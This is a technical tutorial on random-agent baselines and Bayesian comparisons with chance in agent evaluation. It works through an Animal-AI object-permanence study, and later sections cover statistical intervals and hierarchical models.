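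Separate results also let a researcher compare the tested agent with the walker that moves most like it, such as one that also crosses the arena in long, nearly straight lines. Bond, Cook and Lamb went further and simulated rats and pigeons that each drew their turns from a real animal's record. The equivalent for an AI agent is a random-action agent that draws its actions and durations from the tested agent's log. If the tested agent clearly beats this copy, its habits of movement alone do not explain its success. The log should come from other tasks, such as the controls, because an agent that heads straight for a hidden ball will leave long forward runs in its log, and a copy built from that log would have part of the skill the researcher is trying to detect.

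### Tuning a baseline on the test tasks

Using the random agent that scores best on the test tasks inflates the baseline. Suppose a researcher runs 20 random agents for 100 episodes each, and all have a true pass rate of 3%. The best will score about 6.5% on average, by luck alone. With 1,000 episodes each, the best will still score about 4%. A tested agent with a true rate of 6% would look no better than chance against the 100-episode baseline, so the inflation can hide a real difference.

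The researcher can remove this luck by rerunning the winner with new seeds and using only the new score. However, the winning settings may still suit the test layouts. If every reward lies about 20 steps ahead of the start, a grid search will favour moves of about 20 steps, and the winner will pass more often even with new seeds. The search has put information about where the rewards are into an agent that is supposed to have none. With enough adjustable settings, a "random" agent could end up following a fixed route to the goal. The researcher can limit this by keeping the number of settings small and choosing their values on separate tasks, for instance half of the layouts, with the other half kept for the comparison.

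Rahtz and colleagues chose their two limits using the same six versions of the arena they used for evaluation. This was reasonable for their purposes, because they wanted to confirm that the task was not too easy, and a generous baseline makes the trained agent's lead look smaller. But they also measured safety, and their search maximised only apples. The random agent fell off the cliff edge in about half of its episodes. With different limits, it might have fallen less often while eating fewer apples, so this figure may not be the best that random movement could do on safety.

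### Matching the tested agent's conditions

The random agents need the same interface, time limit, starting positions and pass mark as the tested agent, and a mismatch in any of these can go unnoticed.

The interface includes how often an agent gets to choose. Some learning programs repeat each action for, say, four steps before choosing again. If the random agent runs through the same software and holds each action for five choices, the action lasts 20 steps, which raises the typical distance in the earlier table from 29 to 51. The random agent should also have the same list of actions as the tested agent, because a baseline that can reverse is a poor guide to what an agent that can't reverse would achieve by luck.

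An agent's starting position includes the direction it faces. In the apple task, the agent always started facing the centre of the arena, whereas in a foraging task by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues it started with a random rotation. A forward-moving walker that starts facing the reward will often bump into it on its first move. If the tested agent had that advantage, the random agents should have it too.

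In Animal-AI, the pass mark depends on the time limit, so giving the random agents a longer limit, perhaps to collect more passes, changes both the time they have and the score they need. The baseline should also use the same measure as the study's results. If the study reports the average number of apples eaten, a pass rate for random agents would be no use.

### How many episodes to run

For independent episodes, the number needed to estimate a pass rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

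*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*².

For a pass rate of 3% and a margin of 1 percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97/0.0001, or about 1,100 episodes. Halving the margin takes four times as many. A pass rate of 10% needs about 3,500 episodes for the same 1-point margin. The researcher doesn't know *p* in advance, so a short pilot run helps to estimate it.

In their foraging experiment, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues ran each agent for 100 episodes. That was enough to separate average scores that were far apart, but it would be too few to estimate a low pass rate. If a random agent's true rate were 3%, the margin of error would be 3.3 percentage points, and the agent would have about a 5% chance of never passing. When a random agent passes none of *n* episodes, a rough upper limit for its true rate is 3/*n*, so zero passes in 100 episodes is still compatible with a rate of 3%.

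Episodes are often not independent. If some layouts are much easier to pass by luck than others, 25 runs of one layout give less information about tasks of that kind than single runs of 25 layouts. The intraclass correlation *ρ* measures this dependence. It is 0 when runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when runs of the same task always have the same result. With *k* runs per task, the required number of episodes is multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

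The hidden-ball tests that Voudouris, Liu and colleagues adapted from the chick experiment show the effect. Running a random agent 25 times on each of the 126 tests produced 3,150 episodes, with a pass rate near 3%. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 (an invented value), they would be equivalent to about 930 independent episodes, and the margin would be 1.1 points. More layouts would reduce the margin, but more runs of the same 126 would help very little. At this correlation, reaching a 1-point margin takes about 3,800 episodes with 25 runs per layout, or about 1,600 with 5 runs per layout.

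This correction applies when the claim is about a kind of task and the layouts are a sample of such tasks. If the claim is only about those 126 layouts, the differences between them don't add sampling error, and running each layout more times does make the estimate more precise.

Seeds can create a similar problem. A program that resets its random number generator to the same seed at the start of every episode makes the same sequence of choices every time. A thousand episodes on different layouts then test a single sequence of moves, and repeating an episode on the same layout produces a copy. The program should seed the generator once per run and not reset it between episodes.

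### Signs of a faulty baseline

Agents often get stuck against walls. Animal-AI's heuristic agent steers away when its speed drops to almost zero, but a random agent cannot react, so its settings have to let it get free by chance. Suppose a random agent that only moves forward hits a fence head-on. On average, it needs about 13 turns to face away from the fence if its turning angles have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, but only two if it draws them from the full circle. A few backward moves also solve the problem.

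In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) describe a random agent that got stuck in a valley, with no wall to block it. The valley pulled agents in, and the random agent rarely chose the right series of pushes to escape. Yu and colleagues divided the simulated space into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and measured how many cells the agent visited (coverage rate) and how evenly it spread its time among them (coverage entropy). An agent that spent equal time in all 2,500 cells would have an entropy of 11.3 bits, while one that spent all its time in 25 cells would have at most 4.6. Low coverage doesn't always mean the agent is badly designed, because some tasks trap agents that move at random. A useful check is to widen the turning angles or lengthen the actions. If the pass rate then rises sharply, the original pass rate reflected the first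 agent's tendency to get stuck.

When an agent never turns, the cause is usually a programming error, and mixing up units is an easy one to make. If the code draws an angle between −π and π radians but treats it as degrees, dividing by 6 and rounding gives zero turning steps about 95% of the time. The agent then runs into the fence and stays there, so its pass rate is close to zero on any task whose reward isn't straight ahead.

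Counting actions exposes such errors quickly. Rahtz and colleagues plotted how often the action changed in each recording, how many different actions it contained and how many steps had no action. They were checking human players, some of whom had mostly stood idle or walked in a straight line, but the same plots work for random agents. They also watched many recordings at once, at high speed. Another test is to run the agent in a very large empty arena and compare its average squared displacement with the calculated value.

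A pass rate that varies widely between seeds suggests the episodes are not independent. With a true rate of 3% and 200 independent episodes per seed, each seed should give about 6 passes, and results from 2 to 11 are unremarkable. Five seeds with 0, 0, 1, 0 and 29 passes also average 3%, but independent episodes would practically never produce that pattern by chance. The random number generator is probably restarting from the same state in every episode, so each seed produces a fixed route, and one of those routes happens to lead to the reward in many layouts. The pooled rate looks normal in such a case, which is a good reason to publish the results for each seed.

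## A full comparison: object permanence in Animal-AI

The 2024 object-permanence study by Voudouris, Liu and colleagues uses most of the tools described so far. The team tested random agents, a heuristic agent, trained agents and children on the same kinds of task, and concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence. The published pass rates support that conclusion and also show how easily a study with fewer comparisons could have reached a different one.

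### The agents, the children and the tasks

The random agents were the cohort of five described in the previous section, with 25 runs per task. The heuristic agent followed a few fixed rules: approach a reward if one is in view, move away from a death zone, and go round a wall if one is in front or the agent has stopped moving. It had no memory, so it could not respond to a ball that had gone out of sight. It ran every task with five seeds.

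Five agents learned with PPO and five with Dreamer-v3. PPO adjusts the policy directly to make actions that led to reward more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict the results of actions. Each algorithm trained one agent on each of the same five task sets, and the agents are numbered by set. Set 1 contained only the basic tasks, and agents trained on it for 2 million steps. Set 2 added 300 control tasks (4 million steps), and set 3 instead added all the control tasks (8 million steps). Sets 4 and 5 matched sets 2 and 3, respectively, but also included 300 of the hidden-object tests (6 million and 10 million steps).

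The agents played 4,202 tasks. The basic tasks involve visible rewards, ramps, simple detours and death zones. (The paper counts 240 of them, but its total and its pass rates fit 246.) The rest belong to three families, each with control tasks and hidden-object tests:

| Family | What happens to the ball | Controls | Hidden-object tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cups | It drops into one of three walled enclosures, each with its own ramp | 432 | 1,512 |
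| Grid | It drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor | 240 | 192 |
| Chick | It rolls to one side, sometimes behind a wall | 1,454 | 126 |

Thirty children aged four to seven played 38 of the hidden-object tests after a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks. These add up to 49, although the paper gives the total as 51.

### What each comparison rules out

The random agents show how often undirected movement reaches the ball. The heuristic agent shows how far an agent can get by steering well and going round obstacles, without remembering anything. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues required an agent to beat both before they counted its score as robust evidence of object permanence. The children show that the tests can be passed, since a test that everyone fails may be broken or too awkward to control.

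The basic tasks test whether an agent can reach a visible ball at all. The controls keep the ball in view, using transparent or missing walls in the cup tasks and shallow holes in the grid.

A shortcut that works in one family of tasks can fail in another. Going to where the ball was last visible should work in the cup and grid tasks, but it fails in some chick tasks because of their blackouts. The largest-wall rule passes many of the chick tasks, but it doesn't help in the cup tasks, where the walls are equal, or in the grid tasks, which have no walls.

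Neither rule works everywhere, but an agent with both could do well in all three families if it could choose between them, for example by using the largest-wall rule after a blackout. In some blackout tasks, only one wall is tall enough to hide the ball, so the agent can find it by elimination without having noticed which way it was rolling. Reporting those tasks separately would make the chick results easier to interpret.

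### The pass rates

The table gives the percentage of episodes passed. It leaves out five of the trained agents, none of which passed more than 5% of the hidden-object tests in any family.

| | Basic | Cups, control | Grid, control | Chick, control | Cups, hidden | Grid, hidden | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.44 | 12.50 | 8.72 | 7.15 | 6.65 | 3.27 | 3.08 |
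| Heuristic agent | 98.54 | 41.76 | 58.00 | 68.38 | 11.46 | 3.85 | 48.57 |
| PPO 1 | 75.20 | 5.43 | 28.33 | 11.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 5 | 5.28 | 0 | 4.58 | 0.55 | 0 | 3.13 | 0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.49 | 4.17 | 44.17 | 12.86 | 2.12 | 3.65 | 6.73 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.29 | 1.16 | 70.42 | 40.58 | 0 | 5.73 | 21.43 |
| Dreamer 4 | 10.98 | 6.48 | 20.83 | 26.62 | 7.01 | 5.73 | 25.40 |
| Children | 98.61 | 47.22 | 70.83 | 70.83 | 60.78 | 69.18 | 68.18 |

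The random agents pass 34.44% of the basic tasks but only 3.08% of the hidden-object chick tasks, so the battery has no single chance level, and their overall rate of 8.91% is a misleading reference point. PPO 1 looks random at 9.09% overall, but it passes three quarters of the basic tasks and none of the 1,830 hidden-object tests. Overall rates also depend on the mix of tasks. The children passed 73.63% overall, but their rates by task type would average about 66% with the agents' mix of tasks.

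In the hidden-cup tests, the random agents' 6.65% is far below the nominal chance rate of one third, because they seldom get into a cup. The heuristic agent gets into cups much more often. If its 41.76% on the controls is roughly how often it enters a cup, guessing would give it about 14% on the hidden versions, and it scored 11.46%. Its lead over the random agents therefore probably comes from better climbing. Better climbing alone can't explain the children's 60.78%, because even a perfect climber that guessed would pass only a third of the time, assuming the ball is equally likely to be in each cup.

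The chick tests show why beating random agents isn't enough. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 passed 21.43% and 25.40% of them, seven or eight times the random agents' rate. The five random agents averaged 3.08%, so none of them can have passed more than 15.4%, and both Dreamer agents beat every one of them. But the heuristic agent, which has no memory, passed 48.57%, probably because its rule for getting round walls often takes it to where the ball is hidden. Someone who had compared Dreamer only with random agents could easily have concluded that it had some object permanence.

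### Comparing the drop from control to test

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues tested whether each agent did worse when the ball was hidden, and took the heuristic agent's drop as confirmation that it lacks object permanence. But random agents also do worse on these tests, even though they ignore what they see and so can't be affected by the hiding. With the cups, they pass about half as many hidden-object tests as controls, and even fewer in the other two families. So the controls must also be physically easier, for instance because some of them leave out walls that a random agent would bump into.

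It is fairer to check whether an agent's drop is larger than the random agents' drop. One way to measure a drop is by the odds of passing, which are passes divided by failures. The table shows how many times lower the odds are on the hidden-object tests than on the controls, calculated from the pass rates above.

| | Grid | Chick |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Heuristic agent | 34 | 2.3 |
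| Dreamer 1 | 21 | 2.0 |
| Dreamer 3 | 39 | 2.5 |
| Children | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the chick tasks, the scores of the heuristic agent and Dreamer 3 drop on the hidden versions by about as much as those of agents that can't see at all. The drop is therefore no evidence that hiding the ball affected either agent. The heuristic agent does lack object permanence, but we know that from its code, not from this result.

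The grid is much more informative. Dreamer 1 passed 44.17% of the controls, so it could often reach a ball it could see in a hole, but it passed only 3.65% of the tests. It had trained on neither version, so the difference can't come from practice on one. Dreamer 3 did about as well as the children on the grid controls, but it had trained on those tasks, so some of its drop on the tests may come from unfamiliar layouts.

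### Scores below chance

Every trained agent had practised on the basic tasks, yet six of the ten passed fewer of them than the random agents did. PPO 5 passed 5.28%, while the random agents passed 34.44%. On the hidden-cup tests, the random agents' pass rate implies about 100 passes in 1,512 attempts, but five of the trained agents had none.

A fixed habit is one possible cause. Random agents vary their routes, so they occasionally reach the ball on many layouts, while an agent that always takes the same route will either always reach it or never reach it on a given layout. If that route ends at the fence, the agent may fail a whole family of tasks. If so, its logged positions would follow nearly the same path wherever the ball went.

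Habits can also depend on features irrelevant to the task. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 entries from the original Animal-AI competition. The entries' scores on a simple navigation task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours.

An agent may also get stuck, usually against a wall or the side of a ramp. The log would then show it staying in one place while it keeps choosing to move forwards. A random agent in the same position eventually turns round by chance.

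An agent that stands still can produce similar position data, but for a different reason. Under Animal-AI's reward rules, an agent that does nothing until time runs out finishes with −1, while one that touches a death zone halfway through, having collected nothing, finishes with −1.5. An agent that often hits death zones during training and seldom finds food could therefore learn to stay put, and its recorded actions would include no attempt to move.

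Overtraining is harder to see in the paths alone. Dreamer 1 passed 80.49% of the basic tasks, but the four Dreamer agents with larger training sets passed between 9% and 18%. For both algorithms, agent 5 trained longest and had the lowest overall score. A neural network can lose an earlier skill while it learns a later one, which would fit these results. A researcher could check this by testing copies of an agent saved at different points in training. If early copies pass the basic tasks and later ones fail, the agent has lost the skill. The later copies' paths might also show what replaced it, such as heading for the place where a ramp stood in the newer tasks.

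A score below chance can be evidence that the agent has information about the right answer. Suppose an agent enters a cup in most episodes, but in only 5% of those episodes is it the right cup. Guessing would give 33%, so its choices must depend on something related to where the ball went, even though it uses that information badly. This argument requires the success rate among episodes in which the agent entered a cup, not the pass rate for the whole task.

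Voudouris, Liu and colleagues collected the path data but left them out of their short paper, so readers can't tell from the published results which explanation applies to which agent.

### Weak points in the statistics and the design

The study used a logistic mixed-effects model, which estimates differences in the odds of passing while allowing for repeated attempts by the same participant. It compared the ten trained agents, the heuristic agent and the children with the random agents on seven types of task, for a total of 84 comparisons. The team didn't correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. If none of the agents really differed from chance, about one comparison in 20 would still be significant at the 5% level.

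The correction makes little difference to a gap as large as 25.40% against 3.08%, but it matters for Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 on the hidden-object grid tests. Each passed 11 of 192, and random agents would pass about 6. Both results just reach significance in the paper, and neither is strong evidence.

The paper gives no p-value for 19 of the 84 comparisons, because the agent never passed. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, which isn't finite when the odds are zero, so it can't produce a usable estimate. These 19 comparisons include some of the paper's clearest differences, such as PPO 1's zero passes in 1,512 hidden-cup tests. Even in the 126 chick tests, an agent with an independent 3.08% chance of passing each one would get zero passes only about 2% of the time. A Bayesian estimate avoids the problem because it gives a usable range for the pass rate even after zero passes.

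The paper's entry for Dreamer 1 on the hidden-object chick tests looks wrong. The paper gives a pass rate of 6.73%, but 8 passes out of 126 would be 6.35% and 9 would be 7.14%, so some episodes may be missing. It also marks the result as significant at the 0.001 level, whereas a simple binomial calculation gives a probability of between 2% and 5% for a score this high. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, but the released data is worth checking before relying on that figure.

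The children's results come from few tasks. The children played one cup control, two grid controls and two chick controls, all in the tutorial, which they could repeat as often as they liked. They scored higher on the hidden cups (60.78%) than on the cup control (47.22%), but that may only be because the single control task was awkward or because it came at the start of the session, when they were still learning to steer. Only three of the children were seven years old, so the rise in overall scores from 67.91% at age four to 85.96% at age seven is also uncertain.

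Each training set produced only one agent per algorithm. The sets differ in both content and number of steps, and two agents with the same training can turn out differently by chance. The results therefore can't show which part of the training made Dreamer 5 so much worse than Dreamer 3.

### Foraging, pressing a button and the 900-task testbed

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues used random-action agents in three further experiments. In the foraging task, a tree in the middle of the arena drops ten rewards and the agent has to collect them. PPO and Dreamer-v3, each trained on the task for a million steps, scored significantly higher than the random-action agent over 100 episodes. A heuristic agent that steered towards visible food also did, and its scores did not differ significantly from Dreamer's. Beating chance on this task is therefore evidence only that an agent can steer towards food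 it can see.

In the button-pressing task, modelled on the chambers in which rats press a lever for food, the agent has to press a button and then fetch the reward that appears. Walls surround the button on three sides. Some agents trained only on the full task, while others followed a curriculum that first placed them directly in front of the button, where they were likely to press it by accident. Dreamer-v3 beat the random-action agent with or without the curriculum, but PPO did not differ significantly from it in either case.

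Correcting for multiple comparisons also affects which differences are significant in this experiment. The appendix in Voudouris, Slater and colleagues gives p-values before and after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of comparisons, here 15. Before correction, PPO without the curriculum scored significantly below the random agent (p = 0.02) and the heuristic agent scored significantly above it (p = 0.02). After correction, neither difference is significant (p = 0.31 and p = 0.36).

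On the 900-task testbed, the random-action agent would have placed 60th of 64 in the original competition and PPO 61st. Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th and the heuristic agent 27th. Both PPO and Dreamer had trained on one of the three variants of every task, while the original competitors had seen none of them. But the competition's winner and runner-up were customised versions of PPO, trained for 70 million and 20 million steps. PPO's 61st place therefore reflects one agent and its training, and doesn't show that the algorithm can do no better than chance.

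The paper reports that children were 47 times more likely to pass than the random agent, but 47 is a ratio of odds. On the food-retrieval tasks, the fitted pass rates were about 5% for the random agent and about 70% for the children, roughly 15 times as high.

### What later tests have found

These agents learned from scratch, mostly in a few million steps, and newer systems have done much better on some tests of hidden objects. The test most similar to the three-cup task is the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups around, so the rule of going to where the ball was last visible no longer works. Robot benchmarks have also added swaps. In the shell game from *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), the mugs stay still once they cover the ball, so a robot only has to remember a place. A newer task in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) shuffles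 the cups before the robot may act.

Vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer in text, have improved quickly at the shell game. In March 2026, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* reported that every model it covered scored near chance. By November, Ye, Xu and colleagues had found in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) that two leading models scored between 84% and 100% on five-swap videos when they could reason in writing before answering. Models that answered immediately still scored near one third.

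Longer games were harder. With 16 swaps, Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 34%, while GPT-6 Sol still scored 78%. Ye and colleagues also built a model that carries information from one group of frames to the next. After training on games with up to eight swaps of cups or cards, it scored 100% with five swaps and 91% with 16, without written reasoning. The five-swap scores are far too high for guessing, so failure at 16 swaps is stronger evidence about how many swaps a model can follow than about whether it treats the hidden ball as still existing.

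One third is a more reasonable chance level here than in Animal-AI, because the model doesn't have to climb a ramp before it can choose. That level can still be wrong, since Ye and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if their software couldn't read it. One model scored 15% on games with 50 swaps, which is lower than guessing should produce and may reflect unreadable answers or a bias in its choices.

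Other recent results are weaker. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden region was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. For one version, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at the moment the ball was hidden, but in none about a quarter of a second later.

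Nominal chance in this test is 50%, but Xie and Alanwar also ran scenes in which the ball had never appeared, and used the results as the baseline for a model with no memory. For a stationary ball, the same version favoured the scene with the ball in 41% of cases on average, starting about half a second after the ball was hidden. That is below nominal chance but well above the 7% or less in the scenes without a ball, so the model had retained some information about the ball. Copying the last visible image, which serves as the heuristic agent here, gave 97% to 98%.

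Brief extra training on scenes with containers taught the model to predict that a ball was still inside a closed box. It also raised the model's score on a standard test of intuitive physics from 84.2% to 93.3%. But extra training without containers raised that score too, so the improvement was not evidence that the model had learned about hidden objects.

Robots still find such tasks difficult. In *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot on six tasks that depend on earlier events, including one where it has to uncover coloured blocks in a set order after they have been hidden under identical cups. With a compact visual memory, the robot succeeded in 64 of 300 episodes. The same system with no record of earlier frames succeeded in 23, over a third as many, even though the tasks were chosen for their dependence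 on memory.

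## Testing whether an agent differs from chance

A Bayesian estimate can compare an agent with chance even if the agent never passed, unlike the p-values in the object-permanence study. It also shows how large or small the difference could be. The simplest version needs only two pass rates, but real studies usually need a hierarchical model because they run several agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

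### Comparing two pass rates

Suppose random agents pass 66 of 1,000 episodes (6.6%), which is close to their rate on the hidden-cup tests, and a tested agent passes 5 of 40 (12.5%). Suppose also, for now, that all the episodes are independent.

If an agent's true pass rate is *θ*, the probability of *k* passes in *n* episodes is proportional to *θ*^*k* × (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *k*). With a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally probable, the posterior is proportional to the same expression. This is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). The random agents' posterior is Beta(67, 935), with a mean of 6.7% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The tested agent's is Beta(6, 36), with a mean of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Its mean is higher than the observed pass rate of 12.5% because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one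 pass and one failure to the data.

The difference between the two rates has no simple formula, but a computer can sample it. This Python-style code draws 100,000 values from each posterior, subtracts them in pairs and finds the highest-density interval (HDI):

```
random_rate = beta.rvs(67, 935, size=100000)
tested_rate = beta.rvs(6, 36, size=100000)
diff = sort(tested_rate - random_rate)
width = diff[95000:] - diff[:5000]
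i = argmin(width)
hdi = diff[i], diff[i + 95000]
```

Once the differences are sorted, any interval from one value to the value 95,000 places later contains 95% of them. The code measures all such intervals and keeps the shortest.

The 95% HDI for the difference in pass rates goes from −2.1 to 18.3 percentage points. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with an agent that does no better than chance, but also with one that passes almost four times as often. About 94% of the draws are above zero, so the probability that the tested agent's true pass rate is higher than the random agent's is about 94%.

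Suppose the agent passes 50 of 400 episodes, which is again 12.5%. Its posterior is Beta(51, 351), and the HDI of the difference narrows to between 2.4 and 9.6 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, and the probability that the agent's true rate is higher than the random agent's is over 99.9%.

### What the interval means

The 95% HDI is the set of values whose posterior density is at least *k*, where *k* is the highest threshold that leaves 95% of the probability inside the set. If the posterior has a single peak, the set is one interval, and the density is usually equal at its two ends. If there are two peaks, the HDI can be two separate intervals, which the code above would wrongly join.

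The main alternative to the HDI is the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. The two are nearly identical unless the posterior is skewed. For the agent with 5 passes in 40, the HDI of the pass rate is 4.7% to 24.9% and the equal-tailed interval is 5.6% to 26.2%. The difference matters more for an agent that never passes. PPO 1 failed all 126 hidden-object chick tests, so its most probable pass rate is zero. The HDI, 0 to 2.3%, includes zero, but the equal-tailed interval, 0.02% to 2.9%, does not.

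A drawback of the HDI is that it depends on the scale. Many models work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Calculating the HDI from the same agent's log-odds and converting its ends back to pass rates gives about 6% to 27% rather than 5% to 25%, because changing the scale changes where the density is highest. The equal-tailed interval doesn't have this problem, because the conversion keeps the values in the same order. A paper that reports an HDI should therefore state whether it was calculated from probabilities or log-odds.

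Published papers use both 94% and 95% HDIs, sometimes in the same paper. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the entries in a contest for cooperative agents with a baseline agent. It plots the differences in log-odds with 95% HDIs, and only five entries were clearly better than the baseline. The next figure uses 94% HDIs. The 94% probably comes from ArviZ, a popular Python library for Bayesian analysis, which long used it as the default, partly to remind people that 95% is arbitrary too. The choice seldom matters. With 5 passes in 40, for example, the HDI of the difference would include zero at any level above about 81%.

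### Small samples

The textbook alternative is a normal approximation, the raw pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 5 passes in 40, it gives 2.3% to 22.7%. With zero passes, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly suggests certainty. Other versions can include impossible values. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* reports a 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.65 for a success rate.

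Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often different kinds of 95% interval contained that accuracy. Intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Intervals from a Beta posterior contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size, as did Wilson intervals, an older method that uses no prior. For 5 passes in 40, the Wilson interval is 5.5% to 26.1%, almost the same as the equal-tailed Bayesian interval.

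Based on simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also favours the Wilson interval for a single pass rate with fewer than 100 items, and strongly advises against the bootstrap at these sizes. The bootstrap resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the average varies. It was overconfident in almost all the simulated conditions. It also can't estimate the uncertainty in the pass rate of an agent that never passes, because every resample of zeros is all zeros.

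The two papers disagree about paired data, where both agents attempt the same items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo found that an adjusted version of the normal approximation, the Bonett–Price interval, was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster. Either method would suit a study with one tested agent, one random agent and one run per layout, but they weren't designed for five random agents, ten trained agents and repeated runs.

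### The hierarchical model

Repeated runs on the same problem are not independent, so *EpiBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data analysis, averages the three attempts at each problem and computes its intervals from those averages. A hierarchical model instead uses the individual results and also estimates how much tasks and agents vary.

In the model below, *i* stands for an agent and *j* for a task:

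```
pass[i, j]     ~ Bernoulli(p[i, j])
log-odds of p[i, j] = task[j] + agent[i]

task[j]        ~ Normal(mu, sd_task)
agent[i]       ~ Normal(0, sd_random)      if i is a random agent
agent[i]       ~ Normal(m, sd_trained)     if i is a trained agent
```

In the first line, each episode passes with probability *p* and otherwise fails. The second line gives the log-odds of a pass as the sum of a task effect, which is higher for easier tasks, and an agent effect, which is higher for better agents. The other lines describe how these effects vary. The random agents' average effect is set to zero, so a tested agent's effect is its difference from the average random agent. If that average were not fixed, we could add any number to all the agent effects and subtract it from all the task effects without changing the probabilities.

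The same effect on the log-odds scale changes the pass rate by different amounts on different tasks. An effect of 1 raises the pass rate from a random agent's 6.65% to about 16% on one task, and from 34% to about 59% on another.

In the object-permanence study, an agent's lead clearly varied between tasks, which the model doesn't allow for. Relative to the random agents, Dreamer 1 had an effect of about 2.1 on the basic tasks and −1.2 on the hidden-cup tests. The analyst should therefore add an effect for each combination of agent and task type, and report the lead for each type separately. The random agents need these effects too, because different ones get lucky on different tasks.

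An analyst can also use the model to estimate how an agent does on the layouts in the study, or how it would do on new layouts of the same kind. For the study's layouts, the analyst averages over their estimated effects. For new layouts, the analyst draws new task effects from the fitted distribution, which gives a wider interval. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency, NIST, apply a closely related model to 22 language models and call these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, respectively. According to *NIST's New Report*, the agency's summary of that work, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The hierarchical approach gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it relies on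 more assumptions.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model estimates the pass rates of several agents by moving each agent's estimate towards its group's average, and moves it further when the agent has played fewer episodes. This method, called partial pooling, is a compromise between estimating each agent separately, which gives erratic estimates when there are few episodes, and combining all the agents, which hides any differences between them.

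Suppose the pass rates in a group follow a Beta(4, 36) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. The estimate for each agent is then (passes + 4)/(episodes + 40), as if every agent had already played 40 episodes and passed 4 of them:

| Agent | Passes | Raw rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 30% | 16.7% |
| B | 60 of 200 | 30% | 26.7% |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0% | 6.7% |

Agents A and B have the same raw rate, but A's could easily be due to luck, so the model moves A's rate more than halfway to the group average. The logistic model makes the same kind of adjustment on the log-odds scale, but it estimates the group's average and spread from the data instead of taking them as given.

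The random agents need their own group because, if a capable agent shared a group with five random ones, the model would pull the capable agent's estimate down towards chance and the random agents' estimates up. A single tested agent can't form a useful group, since one agent gives almost no information about a spread, so it is simpler to give its effect its own wide prior.

Priors also keep the estimate finite for an agent that never passes, because a normal prior centred on zero makes extreme effects improbable. The size of the estimate still depends on the prior. For PPO 1 on the chick tests, where random agents passed 3.08%, the most probable effects under prior standard deviations of 1, 2 and 5 correspond to pass rates of about 1%, 0.4% and 0.1%. But if the 126 episodes are independent, all three priors give a probability below 2% that PPO 1 is better than the average random agent, so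 the evidence that it is worse than chance is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much worse.

### HiBayES and related work

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for models of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, a language model answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average of all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is halfway between the results for the two subjects, and its wide interval reflects how much they differ. The random agents' overall rate of 8.91% in the object-permanence study had the same weakness as the plain average.

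The priors in these examples are not always suitable for comparisons with chance. One HiBayES model uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the standard deviation between language models. Even towards the upper end of that prior, nearly all models have odds of success within a factor of about 1.5 of the average. The prior did no harm there because there were thousands of answers, which can outweigh a prior. But Dreamer 3's odds of passing the chick tests were almost nine times those of the random agents, and with only 40 episodes per agent, such a prior could hide a difference of that size.

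HiBayES also handles tasks that an agent either always passes or always fails. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern when they ran four language models on GAIA, a test with 165 practical tasks, with about ten attempts at each task. A beta-binomial model fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial one. This model draws the agent's probability of success on each task from a Beta(*pφ*, (1 − *p*)*φ*) distribution with mean *p*. A small *φ* pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The intraclass correlation from the section on building random agents equals 1/(1 + *φ*), so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to *φ* = 9.

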